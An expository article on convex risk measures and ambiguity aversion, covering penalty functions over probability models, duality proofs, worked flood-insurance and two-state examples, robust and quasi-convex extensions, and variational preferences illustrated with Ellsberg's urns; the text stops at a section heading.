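# Convex risk measures that penalise candidate probability models, and what they say about aversion to ambiguity

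## Measuring risk when the right probability model is unknown

A convex risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain financial position into a capital requirement, the amount of money its holder must set aside before a regulator or risk manager will accept the position. The rule is called convex because a mixture of two positions never needs more capital than the average of their separate requirements. Mathematicians working on finance and insurance developed these measures around 2000, largely in reaction to the faults of Value at Risk, then the industry's standard measure.

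Under mild technical conditions, every convex risk measure can be calculated by finding the expected loss under each of many candidate probability models, subtracting a penalty for the model's implausibility, and keeping the largest result. This approach is suitable when nobody knows the right probabilities, and economists have shown that it also describes the choices of a person who dislikes not knowing them.

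### Positions, models and ambiguity

The theory starts from a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which will occur. An insurer with a single flood policy needs only two states, flood and no flood. A position X gives a net payoff in each state, discounted to today's money, and the loss is L = −X. If the policy pays 100 after a flood, then, ignoring the premium, L is 100 in the flood state and 0 in the other. A probability model Q gives each state a probability, and the expected loss E_Q[L] is the average of the losses weighted by those probabilities. If Q puts the chance of a flood at 10%, the expected loss is 10.

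Economists reserve the word "risk" for cases like roulette, where the player knows the probabilities but not the outcome. When the probabilities themselves are in doubt, they speak of ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Suppose the insurer asks three hydrologists for the chance of a flood and they answer 10%, 20% and 50%. If it averages these to about 27% and treats that figure as the known probability, it gets the same expected loss as if all three had answered 27%, so it loses the information that they disagree.

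### Risk as a capital requirement

To define a risk measure, one first decides which positions are acceptable as they stand. The risk of X is then the least amount of cash m that makes X acceptable when the holder adds it to the position and invests it safely:

ρ(X) = inf { m : X + m is acceptable }.

Here inf, short for infimum, means the smallest such amount or, if there is no smallest, the limit of ever smaller ones. If ρ(X) is negative, the holder could withdraw cash and still pass. Four properties matter for what follows.

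- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A position that is never worse cannot need more capital.
- Cash invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m. Ten units of cash already in the position are ten units that the holder need not raise.
- Convexity: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1. An investor who splits a budget between two positions should not pay for having diversified.
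- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0. Twice the position needs twice the capital.

A rule with the first three properties is a convex risk measure, and a rule with all four is a coherent one. In *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, Föllmer and Schied (2002) dropped the fourth property, the contested one, because risk can grow faster than the size of a position. A very large holding, for example, may be hard to sell, which adds a liquidity risk that a small holding does not carry. If an empty position needs no capital, convexity implies that doubling a position at least doubles its capital requirement, and may more than double it.

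Positive homogeneity is still useful in practice. Together with convexity, it implies subadditivity, ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). As Föllmer and Schied point out in *Convex and coherent risk measures* (2008), a bank can then give each trading desk its own risk limit and be sure that its total risk does not exceed the sum of the limits.

Value at Risk at the 5% level is the least capital that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below 5%. It has every property on the list except convexity. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, show this failure with two events that are each rare enough to be ignored alone, although the probability that at least one occurs is too high. Suppose two bonds default independently, each with probability 4%. An investor who puts everything into one bond loses 100 if it defaults. The chance of a loss is 4%,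 so the Value at Risk is zero. An investor who puts half into each bond has a 7.84% chance of losing something. This is above 5%, so the Value at Risk rises to 50, even though splitting the money cuts the chance of losing 100 from 4% to 0.16%.

The same example reveals another fault in Value at Risk, which ignores the size of a shortfall and counts only its probability. If the single bond could lose a million instead of 100, its Value at Risk would still be zero. Neither fault appears when positions are jointly normal, because Value at Risk is then the expected loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which is convex at the levels people use.

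Value at Risk also needs a single probability model, usually estimated from past observations. The Turner Review, published by Britain's Financial Services Authority in 2009 after the banking crisis, criticised excessive reliance on such a model and raised the problem of Knightian uncertainty. According to Föllmer and Weber, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded with a "stressed" Value at Risk that uses alternative models drawn from periods of financial stress. This adds a second model without specifying how seriously to take it.

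### The largest penalised expected loss

The central formula handles many models at once and grades them:

ρ(X) = sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − α(Q) }.

Here sup, for supremum, means the largest value, or the limit of ever larger values if there is no largest. The penalty function α assigns to each candidate model Q an amount in the same units as the loss. A penalty of zero leaves the expected loss under that model unreduced. A model with a large penalty determines the capital only if the expected loss under it is large enough to make up for the penalty, and an infinite penalty excludes the model. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, compare the models to stress tests that one takes more or less seriously. They also emphasise that the axioms involve no probabilities and that the models enter only through the formula. For a finite set of states, Föllmer and Schied proved in 2002 that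 every convex risk measure has this form for some α, and that every such formula with a penalty bounded below defines a convex risk measure.

To see how the grading works for the flood policy, suppose the insurer admits only the three hydrologists' models, regards 10% as the most plausible, and sets the penalties as follows.

| Chance of flood | Penalty | Expected loss, cover of 100 | After penalty | Expected loss, cover of 200 | After penalty |
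|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 16 | 40 | 36 |
| 50% | 46 | 50 | 4 | 100 | 54 |

With cover of 100, the insurer needs capital of 16, and the 20% model is the worst-case model, the one that attains the supremum. Doubling the cover more than triples the requirement, to 54, and makes the 50% model the worst case. The penalties stay the same while the stake grows, so a model too implausible to matter for a small policy can determine the capital for a large one.

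This shift cannot happen with a coherent risk measure, because it either includes a model without penalty or excludes it. If the insurer included the 10% and 20% models and excluded the third, it would need 20 for the smaller policy and exactly 40 for the larger.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of taking the worst expected value over a set of models predates mathematical finance. Peter Huber gave axioms for such "upper expectations" in *Robust Statistics* (1981) and proved that, with finitely many states, any rule satisfying them is the largest expectation over some set of models. Today these rules would be called coherent risk measures.

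Actuaries arrived at convex risk measures through insurance pricing. Deprez and Gerber (1985), in *On convex principles of premium calculation*, studied rules that set a premium for an uncertain claim. An insurer who takes on a claim holds minus that claim as a position, so the premium is the capital that makes the position acceptable. As Föllmer and Knispel observe, these premium rules are therefore convex risk measures, up to a change of sign, if they also meet a "no ripoff" condition, which requires that the premium not exceed the largest possible claim. The 1985 paper does not contain the formula with the penalty.

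Finance took up the subject with *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999). The paper proposed the four properties that define coherence and tested existing methods against them, including quantile-based methods such as Value at Risk and the margin rules of American securities regulators. David Heath, one of its four authors, objected in a talk of the same title that Value at Risk "can discourage diversification" and gives a firm no way to divide a risk limit among its activities.

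Convex risk measures were introduced three times soon after coherent ones. Heath presented the penalised formula for finitely many states in a plenary lecture in Paris in 2000. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, derived it from convex duality, which represents convex functions by linear ones, and Föllmer and Schied published their version the same year. Besides liquidity, Föllmer and Schied were motivated by limits on trading. A bank may be allowed to offset a position by trading other assets, but only within limits on how much of each it holds. The capital it needs after the best permitted trades then defines a convex risk measure, which need not be coherent even if the bank started from a coherent one.

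### How far apart two models are

None of this history determines which penalty to use. A natural choice is one that grows with the distance between Q and a trusted model, and two ways of measuring distance between probability models are in common use.

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to the same states. It is the expected logarithm of their ratio, with the expectation taken under Q:

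KL(Q|P) = E_Q[ log(dQ/dP) ].

When there are finitely many states, dQ/dP is each state's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Relative entropy is zero when the models coincide and infinite when Q gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under P. With the 10% flood model as P, relative entropy is 0.044 for the 20% model and 0.511 for the 50% model. The penalties in the table are these two numbers multiplied by 90. Relative entropy is not symmetric, and swapping the 10% and 50% models gives 0.368 instead of 0.511.

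The Wasserstein distance W2 measures how far one must move probability along the scale of outcomes to turn one model into the other. In general it is the square root of the least mean squared distance over all ways of moving it. For a single loss, quantile functions make the calculation easy. The quantile function g of a model gives, for each s between 0 and 1, the level that the loss stays below with probability s, so that g(0.5) is the median. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2022), in *Convex Risk Measures for the Aggregation of Multiple Information Sources*, use the resulting formula, which for W2 reads

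W2(Q, P) = ( ∫ (g_Q(s) − g_P(s))² ds )^(1/2), with s running from 0 to 1.

W2 is the root mean squared gap between the two models' quantile functions. It can differ sharply from relative entropy. If one model puts the loss at exactly 80 and another at exactly 120, W2 is 40 and the relative entropy is infinite. If the second figure were 80.01, W2 would fall to 0.01, but the relative entropy would still be infinite.

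### Two experts and one loss

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos consider a manager who receives several models of the same risk and cannot dismiss any of them. Their example is an insurance firm with several divisions. Each division's head knows the scenarios that affect that division but may be unaware of others that affect the whole firm. The manager weights each model by the credibility of its source, and equal weights are reasonable when there is no record for judging credibility.

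The smallest case of this kind has two experts, each with weight one half. Both say that a loss L is normal with a standard deviation of 10, but the first puts the mean at 80 and the second at 120. Their quantile functions differ by 40 at every level, so W2 between the two models is 40. The relative entropy is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance, which is 1,600/200 = 8.

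The experts' disagreement is large compared with the risk in either model. The first expert's model gives a loss above 120 a probability of about 1 in 30,000, while the second's gives it 1 in 2. A manager who trusts the first expert and holds capital equal to the 5% Value at Risk sets aside 96.4. If the second expert is right, the loss will exceed that amount with a probability of about 99%.

A second pair of experts both put the mean at 100, again with a standard deviation of 10. The expected losses average 100 for both pairs, so a manager who only averages them cannot tell the pairs apart. A coherent measure that uses only the experts' own models gives 120 for the pair who disagree and 100 for the pair who agree. It reflects the disagreement, but only by taking the more pessimistic expert's figure in full, regardless of how much weight that expert deserves.

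It is less obvious that a graded penalty built from both experts' models would separate the two pairs, because the penalty is subtracted. When the experts' models are 40 apart, any candidate model is at least 20 away from one of them.

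## How the axioms produce a supremum with a penalty

The axioms determine the form of the rule but leave the choice of penalty open. That choice determines whether the penalty separates experts who disagree from experts who agree. The proof that the axioms determine this form also shows how to recover a penalty from the capital requirements alone.

### From three properties to a set of models

Suppose there are n states, so a loss L is a list of n numbers. Let r(L) = ρ(−L) be the capital that L requires. Raising the loss in any state never lowers r(L), and adding a constant a to the loss in every state adds a to r(L).

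With two states, the graph of r is a surface. Because r is convex and finite, the surface has no jumps, and at each of its points one can place a flat sheet that touches it there and never rises above it. The surface is therefore the upper envelope of all the sheets beneath it. The same holds for any finite number of states. Each sheet has a slope for every state, w = (w₁, …, wₙ), and its height at L is w·L − c, where w·L = w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ and c is a constant. For given slopes, the highest sheet that stays below the graph has the constant

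r*(w) = sup over L of { w·L − r(L) },

which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of r. If r*(w) is infinite, no sheet with those slopes fits under the graph. The envelope of the sheets that do fit is

r(L) = sup over w of { w·L − r*(w) }.

So far the argument has used only convexity, and the slopes could be any numbers. The other two properties ensure that they are probabilities. *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Ruszczyński and Shapiro, 2004) carries out this step for general spaces of positions.

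Monotonicity excludes negative slopes. If the slope for state 1 is −0.2, lowering the loss in that state by t raises w·L by 0.2t. By monotonicity, the capital r(L) does not rise, so the difference w·L − r(L) grows by at least 0.2t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, r*(w) is infinite.

Cash invariance forces the slopes to sum to one. If they sum to 1.1, adding a to the loss in every state raises w·L by 1.1a and r(L) by a, so the difference grows by 0.1a, which increases without limit as a does. If they sum to 0.9, subtracting a from the loss in every state has the same effect.

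The remaining slope vectors w have non-negative entries that sum to one, so each w is a probability model Q. The product w·L is then the expected loss E_Q[L], and the conjugate r*(w) is a penalty α(Q). The envelope is the largest value of E_Q[L] − α(Q) over all models Q.

Conversely, a supremum of this form satisfies the axioms. For a fixed Q, E_Q[L] − α(Q) is monotone, cash-invariant and convex in L, and taking the supremum over Q preserves all three properties. The result now appears in textbooks, for example in the chapter *Dual Representation of Convex and Coherent Risk Measures* (Molchanov and Ziegel, 2026).

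In the proof, the worst-case model is the slope of the sheet that touches the graph at L. If only one sheet touches there, the model's probabilities are the rates at which capital rises with the loss in each state. In the flood example, one more unit of cover therefore requires 0.2 more capital when cover is 100 and 0.5 more when cover is 200.

### The minimal penalty

Föllmer and Schied derived the same formula using the acceptance set A, which contains every position with ρ(X) ≤ 0. This set is convex, and it also contains any position that pays at least as much as one of its members in every state. If X + m is not acceptable, a flat boundary separates it from A. Monotonicity ensures that the direction of this boundary, after rescaling, defines a probability model. Under that model, X + m has a higher expected loss than every acceptable position, so the model is evidence that m is too little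 capital for X.

This geometric route leads to a second expression for the conjugate:

α_min(Q) = sup over all X of { E_Q[−X] − ρ(X) } = sup over acceptable X of E_Q[−X].

The penalty on a model Q is the largest expected loss, under Q, of any position that the rule accepts. A regulator who accepts positions that would lose heavily if Q were right is treating Q as implausible, so Q has a large penalty.

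The two expressions agree because each supremum is at least as large as the other. If X is acceptable, ρ(X) is at most zero, so subtracting it cannot lower E_Q[−X]. The supremum over all positions is therefore at least as large as the supremum over acceptable ones. Conversely, adding cash of ρ(X) to any position X produces an acceptable position with expected loss E_Q[−X] − ρ(X), so every value in the supremum over all positions is the expected loss of some acceptable position.

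No penalty smaller than α_min can produce the same risk measure ρ. If a penalty α yields ρ, then ρ(X) ≥ E_Q[−X] − α(Q) for every X and Q. Rearranging gives α(Q) ≥ E_Q[−X] − ρ(X), and taking the supremum over X gives α(Q) ≥ α_min(Q).

The expression with acceptable positions is useful when a regulator starts from a rule for which positions are acceptable. Föllmer and Schied apply it to rules that limit the expected cost of shortfalls under a single model P. Suppose the regulator accepts a position if the root mean square of its shortfall under P is at most 2, where a gain counts as a shortfall of zero. The minimal penalty on a model Q is then 2 times the root mean square of dQ/dP under P. If P is a fair coin, the penalty is 2 for P itself and 2.56 for a model that gives one side a probability of 0.9. The penalty on P is positive because the holder of an empty position could withdraw 2 units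 of cash and still satisfy the rule. With an exponential cost of shortfalls, the same calculation produces relative entropy.

For a coherent measure, the minimal penalty takes only the values 0 and infinity. Positive homogeneity makes every positive multiple of an acceptable position acceptable too. If some acceptable position has a positive expected loss under Q, the expected losses of its multiples are unbounded, so the penalty is infinite. Otherwise the supremum is 0, which the empty position attains. The models with zero penalty are exactly those under which every position's expected loss is at most its capital requirement.

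### An example with two states

Let q be the probability of a bad state, and let there be two candidate models: q = 0.5 with penalty 0, and q = 0.9 with penalty 3. A position that loses ℓ in the bad state and nothing in the good one has risk

max { 0.5ℓ, 0.9ℓ − 3 }.

A loss of 5 gives 2.5 under the milder model and 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 under the harsher one, so the risk is 2.5. A loss of 10 gives 5 and 9 − 3 = 6, so the risk is 6. As with the flood policy, doubling the position more than doubles the risk. The worst-case model changes from the milder to the harsher one at ℓ = 7.5, where both give 3.75.

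This pair of penalties amounts to an infinite penalty on every other value of q. The minimal penalty is different. By cash invariance, only the gap d between the loss in the bad state and the loss in the good state matters, so the minimal penalty is the supremum over d of qd − max { 0.5d, 0.9d − 3 }. For q between 0.5 and 0.9, this expression rises until d = 7.5 and falls afterwards. Its largest value is 7.5q − 3.75, or

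α_min(q) = 7.5(q − 0.5) for 0.5 ≤ q ≤ 0.9.

Outside this interval the expression grows without limit, and the penalty is infinite. The formula gives 0 at q = 0.5 and 3 at q = 0.9, as it should, but it also gives 1.5 at q = 0.7, a model that the original pair left out. Adding the 0.7 model at that penalty changes nothing:

| Loss in the bad state | q = 0.5, penalty 0 | q = 0.7, penalty 1.5 | q = 0.9, penalty 3 | Risk |
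|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |

A single position in the acceptance set gives the same numbers. It gains 3.75 in the good state, loses 3.75 in the bad one, and is only just acceptable. Its expected loss is 0 at q = 0.5, 1.5 at q = 0.7 and 3 at q = 0.9.

Many different penalties can therefore define the same risk measure. Capital requirements are the same whether the 0.7 model has a penalty of 1.5, 2 or infinity. A penalty of 1 would change the measure, because it would raise the risk of a loss of 7.5 from 3.75 to 4.25. An observer who sees only the capital requirements can infer the minimal penalty, but can learn nothing more about how seriously a regulator takes a model.

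The same ambiguity arises when a firm combines several risk measures by always taking the largest value. Föllmer and Schied show that the result is a convex risk measure, and that one of its penalties gives each model the smallest penalty it has under any of the separate measures. That penalty need not be minimal. The example is such a combination, since each of its two models defines a risk measure on its own.

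A minimal penalty is always convex, so the penalty on a mixture of two models is at most the same mixture of their penalties. Listing a few experts' models with finite penalties therefore admits all their weighted averages. Convexity can also override a stated penalty. Suppose the insurer in the flood example had put a penalty of 20 instead of 4 on the 20% model. A mixture of three parts of the 10% model and one part of the 50% model also puts the probability of a flood at 20%, and its penalty is at most a quarter of 46, or 11.5. The stated penalty of 20 would then have no effect, and the middle hydrologist's model would never determine the capital on its own.

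### Infinitely many states

With finitely many states, a convex risk measure is automatically continuous and some model always attains the supremum. Both properties require extra conditions when the loss can take infinitely many values, as a normally distributed loss can.

For bounded positions, one kind of continuity still holds. If two positions differ by at most ε in every state, monotonicity and cash invariance keep their capital requirements within ε of each other. The duality argument still works, but its slopes may now be finitely additive models, which add up probabilities correctly over finitely many separate events but not necessarily over an infinite sequence of them. Delbaen, in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, uses a theorem of Yosida and Hewitt to split such a model into an ordinary part and a purely finitely additive part. One can cut the state space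 into a sequence of pieces that each have zero probability under the second part, even though the whole space does not.

When the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one simple rule that needs such models sets the capital equal to the upper limit of the loss as the state number grows. The rule is coherent, but a loss confined to finitely many states does not affect the capital. An ordinary model with a finite penalty would therefore have to give every state zero probability. Its probabilities must sum to one, so no ordinary model can represent the rule.

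Continuity from above excludes this case. It requires that when a sequence of positions decreases to X, their capital requirements increase to ρ(X). The rule just described fails because a loss of 1 in the first n states needs no capital for any n, while a loss of 1 in every state needs capital of 1. Föllmer and Schied use a reference model P only to fix which events are impossible. They prove that, for bounded positions, ordinary models then suffice exactly when ρ is continuous from above. Continuity from above is then equivalent to the Fatou property: if a bounded sequence of positions Xₙ converges to X, then ρ(X) ≤ lim inf ρ(Xₙ), so the limit cannot need more capital than the positions that approach it. Föllmer and Weber point out that without a reference model, the Fatou property is still necessary but no longer sufficient in general.

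Even when ordinary models suffice, none of them may attain the supremum. Suppose the capital is the largest possible loss, and the loss is uniform between 0 and 1 under P. Models that concentrate near 1 have expected losses arbitrarily close to 1, but no model that gives zero probability to P's zero-probability events reaches 1. *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* (Föllmer, Schied and Weber, 2007) explains that a worst-case model exists for every bounded position exactly when ρ is continuous from below, meaning that when positions increase to X, their capital requirements decrease to ρ(X). Equivalently, for every number c, the models with a penalty of at most c must form a weakly compact set. Compactness prevents models with low penalties from concentrating their probability on events that are less and less likely under P. The largest-loss rule fails this condition because it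 puts a zero penalty on all of those models.

These conditions rarely cause trouble in practice. On standard probability spaces, continuity from above holds for any convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the loss under P. Föllmer and Weber report that a convex risk measure with a finite value for every position with finite variance, which includes unbounded positions such as normal losses, always attains its supremum. The supremum is then taken over models Q for which dQ/dP has a finite mean square. *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) extends the representation to positions whose payoff changes at most in proportion to the distance between states. Sequences in its version of the Fatou property share a bound on that rate of change instead of a bound on their size.

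### Without cash invariance

Cash invariance assumes that a unit of cash offsets exactly one unit of loss. This is doubtful when future interest rates are uncertain. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) describes a weaker property, cash subadditivity, which El Karoui and Ravanelli introduced in 2009. It requires that ten more units of loss in every state raise the risk by at most ten, and that ten more units of cash lower it by at most ten.

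The weaker property changes what one can conclude from diversification. A measure is quasi-convex if a mixture is never riskier than the riskier of its two parts:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ max { ρ(X), ρ(Y) }.

Together with cash invariance, quasi-convexity implies convexity. Adding ρ(X) in cash to X and ρ(Y) to Y gives two positions with zero risk. By quasi-convexity, their mixture has a risk of at most zero, and removing the cash gives ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y). Without cash invariance, we cannot equalise the two risks this way, and a quasi-convex measure need not be convex.

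The penalty changes as well. Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues (2026), in *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications*, start from a known representation of monotone, quasi-convex measures that are continuous from above:

ρ(X) = sup over Q of R(E_Q[L], Q), where R(t, Q) = inf { ρ(Y) : E_Q[−Y] = t }.

R(t, Q) is the least risk of any position whose expected loss under Q is t. If the risk measure is cash-invariant, R(t, Q) equals t − α_min(Q), so the deduction for Q's implausibility is the same for every t. The deduction may depend on t when cash invariance is dropped.

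The root mean square of the loss under a fair coin, counting gains as zero, is a measure of this kind. A position that loses 10 in the bad state and nothing in the good state has a risk of 7.07. Adding 5 units of cash leaves a loss of 5 in the bad state and a gain of 5 in the good state, and the risk falls by 3.54 rather than 5. For the model that gives the bad state a probability of 0.9, R(t, Q) is 0.78t when t is positive. The deduction is therefore about 22% of the expected loss. It is about 2 when the expected loss is 9 and 20 when it is 90. The risk doubles when the position doubles, yet the deductions are neither zero nor infinite. The zero-or-infinite penalties of coherent measures therefore depend on cash invariance as well as positive homogeneity.

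A quasi-convex measure also has a separate acceptance set for each level of risk r, rather than a single one. Each set defines an ordinary convex risk measure, which is the cash needed to bring the risk down to r. Föllmer and Knispel show how to rebuild the original measure from this family. In the root-mean-square example, the convex measure for r = 2 is the shortfall rule described earlier, with penalties of 2 and 2.56, and at r = 4 both penalties double. *Capturing cash non-additivity and horizon risk via BSDEs and generalized shortfall* (2026) establishes a one-to-one match between a wider class of shortfall measures and such families.

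Quasi-convex measures can answer questions other than how much capital to hold. Föllmer and Weber classify Foster and Hart's index of riskiness as a quasi-convex measure. The index is the wealth at which a person with logarithmic utility is indifferent between taking and refusing a gamble. For an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 100, the index is 600.

### Robust versions and their penalties

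Candidate models represent doubt about probabilities, but a manager may also doubt the payoffs, for instance because a contract is hard to value. Work from 2026 therefore gives each position X an uncertainty set, which contains the positions that X might turn out to be, and defines the robust risk of X as the largest value of ρ over that set. This definition raises the question of how the penalty changes, if at all.

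Moresco, Righi and Pesenti (2026), in *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets*, answer it for convex measures. The robust risk is a supremum over positions in the set and over models, and one can take the two in either order. For a fixed model Q′, the worst expected loss over the set is itself a convex risk measure of X, with a penalty function of its own, β(Q | Q′). Combining the two penalties gives

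α_robust(Q) = inf over Q′ of { α(Q′) + β(Q | Q′) }.

In one example, the payoff may be wrong by up to ε in any state. The robust penalty is then α(Q) − ε and the robust risk is ρ(X) + ε, so this kind of robustness raises the risk of every position by the same amount.

If instead only the root mean square of the error under P has to stay within ε, the penalty on Q falls by ε times the root mean square of dQ/dP, so it falls more for models far from P. In the two-state example, with q = 0.5 as P and ε = 1, the penalties fall from 0 to −1 and from 3 to 1.72. The risk of a loss of 5 rises by 1, from 2.5 to 3.5, while the risk of a loss of 10 rises by 1.28, from 6 to 7.28.

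The formula requires the uncertainty sets to be convex in this sense: when two positions are mixed, any position the mixture might turn out to be must be at least as good as some mixture of what the two might turn out to be. Moresco and colleagues warn that this condition is not always natural. For example, a bank may know the distribution of each of two positions exactly but not how they move together, so only their combination is uncertain. The combination's uncertainty set is then larger than a mixture of the separate sets, and a user of the theorem has to check the condition case by case.

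Centrone and colleagues extend the result to measures that are quasi-convex and cash-subadditive. They keep the same function R, but replace the expected loss of X in it with the worst expected loss over the uncertainty set. They also show that the uncertainty sets alone can make the robust measure quasi-convex, provided that every element of a mixture's uncertainty set also belongs to the uncertainty set of one of its parts. The original measure then only needs to be monotone, so it can be Value at Risk.

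*Robust risk measures* (2026) replaces the worst case with an average of ρ over random changes to the position. The average is still a convex risk measure, and its penalty is related to inf-convolution, which splits an input among several functions so that the sum of their values is as small as possible. In the two-state example, suppose the loss of 7.5 in the bad state could instead be 5 or 10, with equal probability. The risk rises from 3.75 to 6 under the worst-case approach, but only to 4.25 under averaging. If the loss is 2.5 and could instead be 0 or 5, the worst case doubles the risk from 1.25 to 2.5, but the average leaves it at 1.25 because the same probability model attains the supremum for both possible losses.

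## Why the penalty expresses aversion to ambiguity

The axioms behind the penalised supremum concern capital requirements, not attitudes to unknown probabilities. Economists derived the same formula from axioms about what people choose, and their derivation links aversion to ambiguity specifically to convexity.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example of ambiguity aversion in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A bet pays 100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns has a given colour. In their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) report that people are typically indifferent between the two colours in each urn, but prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one.

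No single probability for the unknown urn can explain these choices. A person who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think that red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn. The same reasoning puts black below one half, but the two chances must sum to one. Averaging over the possible proportions does not explain the choices either, because by symmetry the average is one half, which would make the urns equally attractive.

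### From choices to a penalty

The theory describes each option as an act, which assigns to every state a lottery with known probabilities. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g of two acts f and g gives, in each state, f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it involves no ambiguity.

Three of the axioms are conventional: the person can rank all acts consistently, the ranking has no jumps, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The penalty comes mainly from the other two axioms.

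- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as f.
- Weak certainty independence: if a person prefers αf + (1 − α)x to αg + (1 − α)x for some constant act x, the preference survives when any other constant act y replaces x and α stays the same.

In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) proved that a person's choices satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks acts by

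V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }.

Here u(f) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in each state, and p ranges over all probability models. The function c is convex, never negative, and zero for at least one model. Preferences of this form are called variational.

The formula is the earlier one with the sign reversed. If we treat the utilities as a position, then V(f) = −ρ(u(f)) and c is the penalty function, because minimising expected utility plus a penalty is the same as maximising expected loss minus that penalty.

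Föllmer and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that V has the properties of a risk measure with its sign changed. Among constant acts, the axioms reduce to those of ordinary expected utility, which gives u. Every act is as good as some lottery, so they can define V(f) as that lottery's utility.

Weak certainty independence then gives cash invariance. Mixing an act whose utilities are 2X half and half with a lottery of utility zero gives an act with utilities X. Some lottery μ, mixed in the same way, is equally good, so V(X) = ½u(μ). By the axiom, the two mixtures remain equally good when a lottery of utility 2k replaces the zero-utility lottery in both. The first then has utilities X + k and the second has utility ½u(μ) + k, so V(X + k) = V(X) + k.

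Uncertainty aversion makes the valuation concave. If X and Y have the same value, the axiom directly implies that their mixture is worth at least as much. If their values differ, cash invariance extends the result, just as it extended quasi-convexity to convexity for capital requirements.

| Axiom about choices | Property of V | Property of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Does not fall when utility rises in any state | Monotonicity |
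| Weak certainty independence | Rises by k when every utility rises by k | Cash invariance |
| Uncertainty aversion | Concavity | Convexity |
| Full certainty independence | Doubles when every utility doubles | Positive homogeneity |

The last row is the older theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). Their axiom of full certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act never change their ranking, whatever the constant and its weight. A larger weight on the constant shrinks the differences in utility between states, so under this axiom the size of the stakes cannot affect the ranking. Föllmer and colleagues show that the axiom holds exactly when the risk measure is coherent. The penalty is then zero on a set C of models and infinite elsewhere, and the criterion becomes maxmin expected utility, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C.

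Both axioms restrict mixing to constant acts, because other acts can serve as hedges. Föllmer and colleagues give an example with two scenarios. A person thinks scenario 1 slightly more likely than scenario 0 and so prefers a bet on 1 to a bet on 0. If we mix each bet half and half with another bet on 1, the bet on 1 is unchanged, but the bet on 0 becomes an even chance of winning in both scenarios. The person may now prefer that mixture because it removes the ambiguity, although standard expected utility theory rules out such a reversal.

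### What a bet on the unknown urn is worth

To put numbers on Ellsberg's bet, suppose utility equals money and let p be the probability of red in the unknown urn. Take the penalty c(p) = 500(p − ½)², which is zero for an even split and 125 for an urn without a single red ball. A bet that pays s on red is worth

min over p of { sp + 500(p − ½)² }.

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = ½ − s/1000. This is a valid probability for stakes up to 500, and substituting it gives a value of s/2 − s²/2000. For a bet of 100 on red, the worst-case model is p = 0.4. The expected payoff under that model is 40 and the penalty adds 5, so the bet is worth 45. The same bet on the known urn is worth 50. By symmetry, a bet on black from the unknown urn is also worth 45, which gives the pattern Ellsberg described.

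The two bets on the unknown urn can be mixed by drawing a ball and then tossing a fair coin to decide which colour wins. Whatever the colour of the ball, the chance of winning is one half, so the expected payoff is 50 under every model. Since the minimum penalty is zero, the mixture is worth 50, compared with 45 for each bet alone, so mixing removes the whole discount for ambiguity.

The order of events matters. If the coin is tossed first, the person then holds a bet on a single colour and may value it at 45 whichever colour it is. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) built a theory on the reversed order, in which ambiguity aversion appears as a dislike of letting ambiguous events determine which unambiguous act one gets.

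An interval of probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, with no penalty inside it, also gives the bet of 100 a value of 45. The two approaches give different values at other stakes.

| Stake on red | Known urn | Quadratic penalty | Interval from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.95 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 500 | 250 | 125 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 125 | 450 |

The interval reduces the value of the bet by 10% at every stake. The quadratic penalty reduces it by 1% at a stake of 10 and by 50% at a stake of 500, so halving both options can reverse a choice. A person with this penalty prefers 46 for certain to a bet of 100 on red, worth 45, but prefers a bet of 50 on red, worth 23.75, to 23 for certain. Weak certainty independence permits this reversal, while full certainty independence rules it out.

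Above a stake of 500, the worst-case model has no red balls. The expected payoff is then zero and the penalty is 125, so the bet's value stays at 125 however large the stake. Someone with this penalty would prefer 126 for certain to a bet paying a million on red, which is hard to defend. The value is capped because the penalty is finite on a model in which the bet cannot win. If the penalty were infinite for every p below 0.1, a bet with a large stake s would be worth 0.1s + 80, which keeps rising with s.

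### A lower penalty means more aversion

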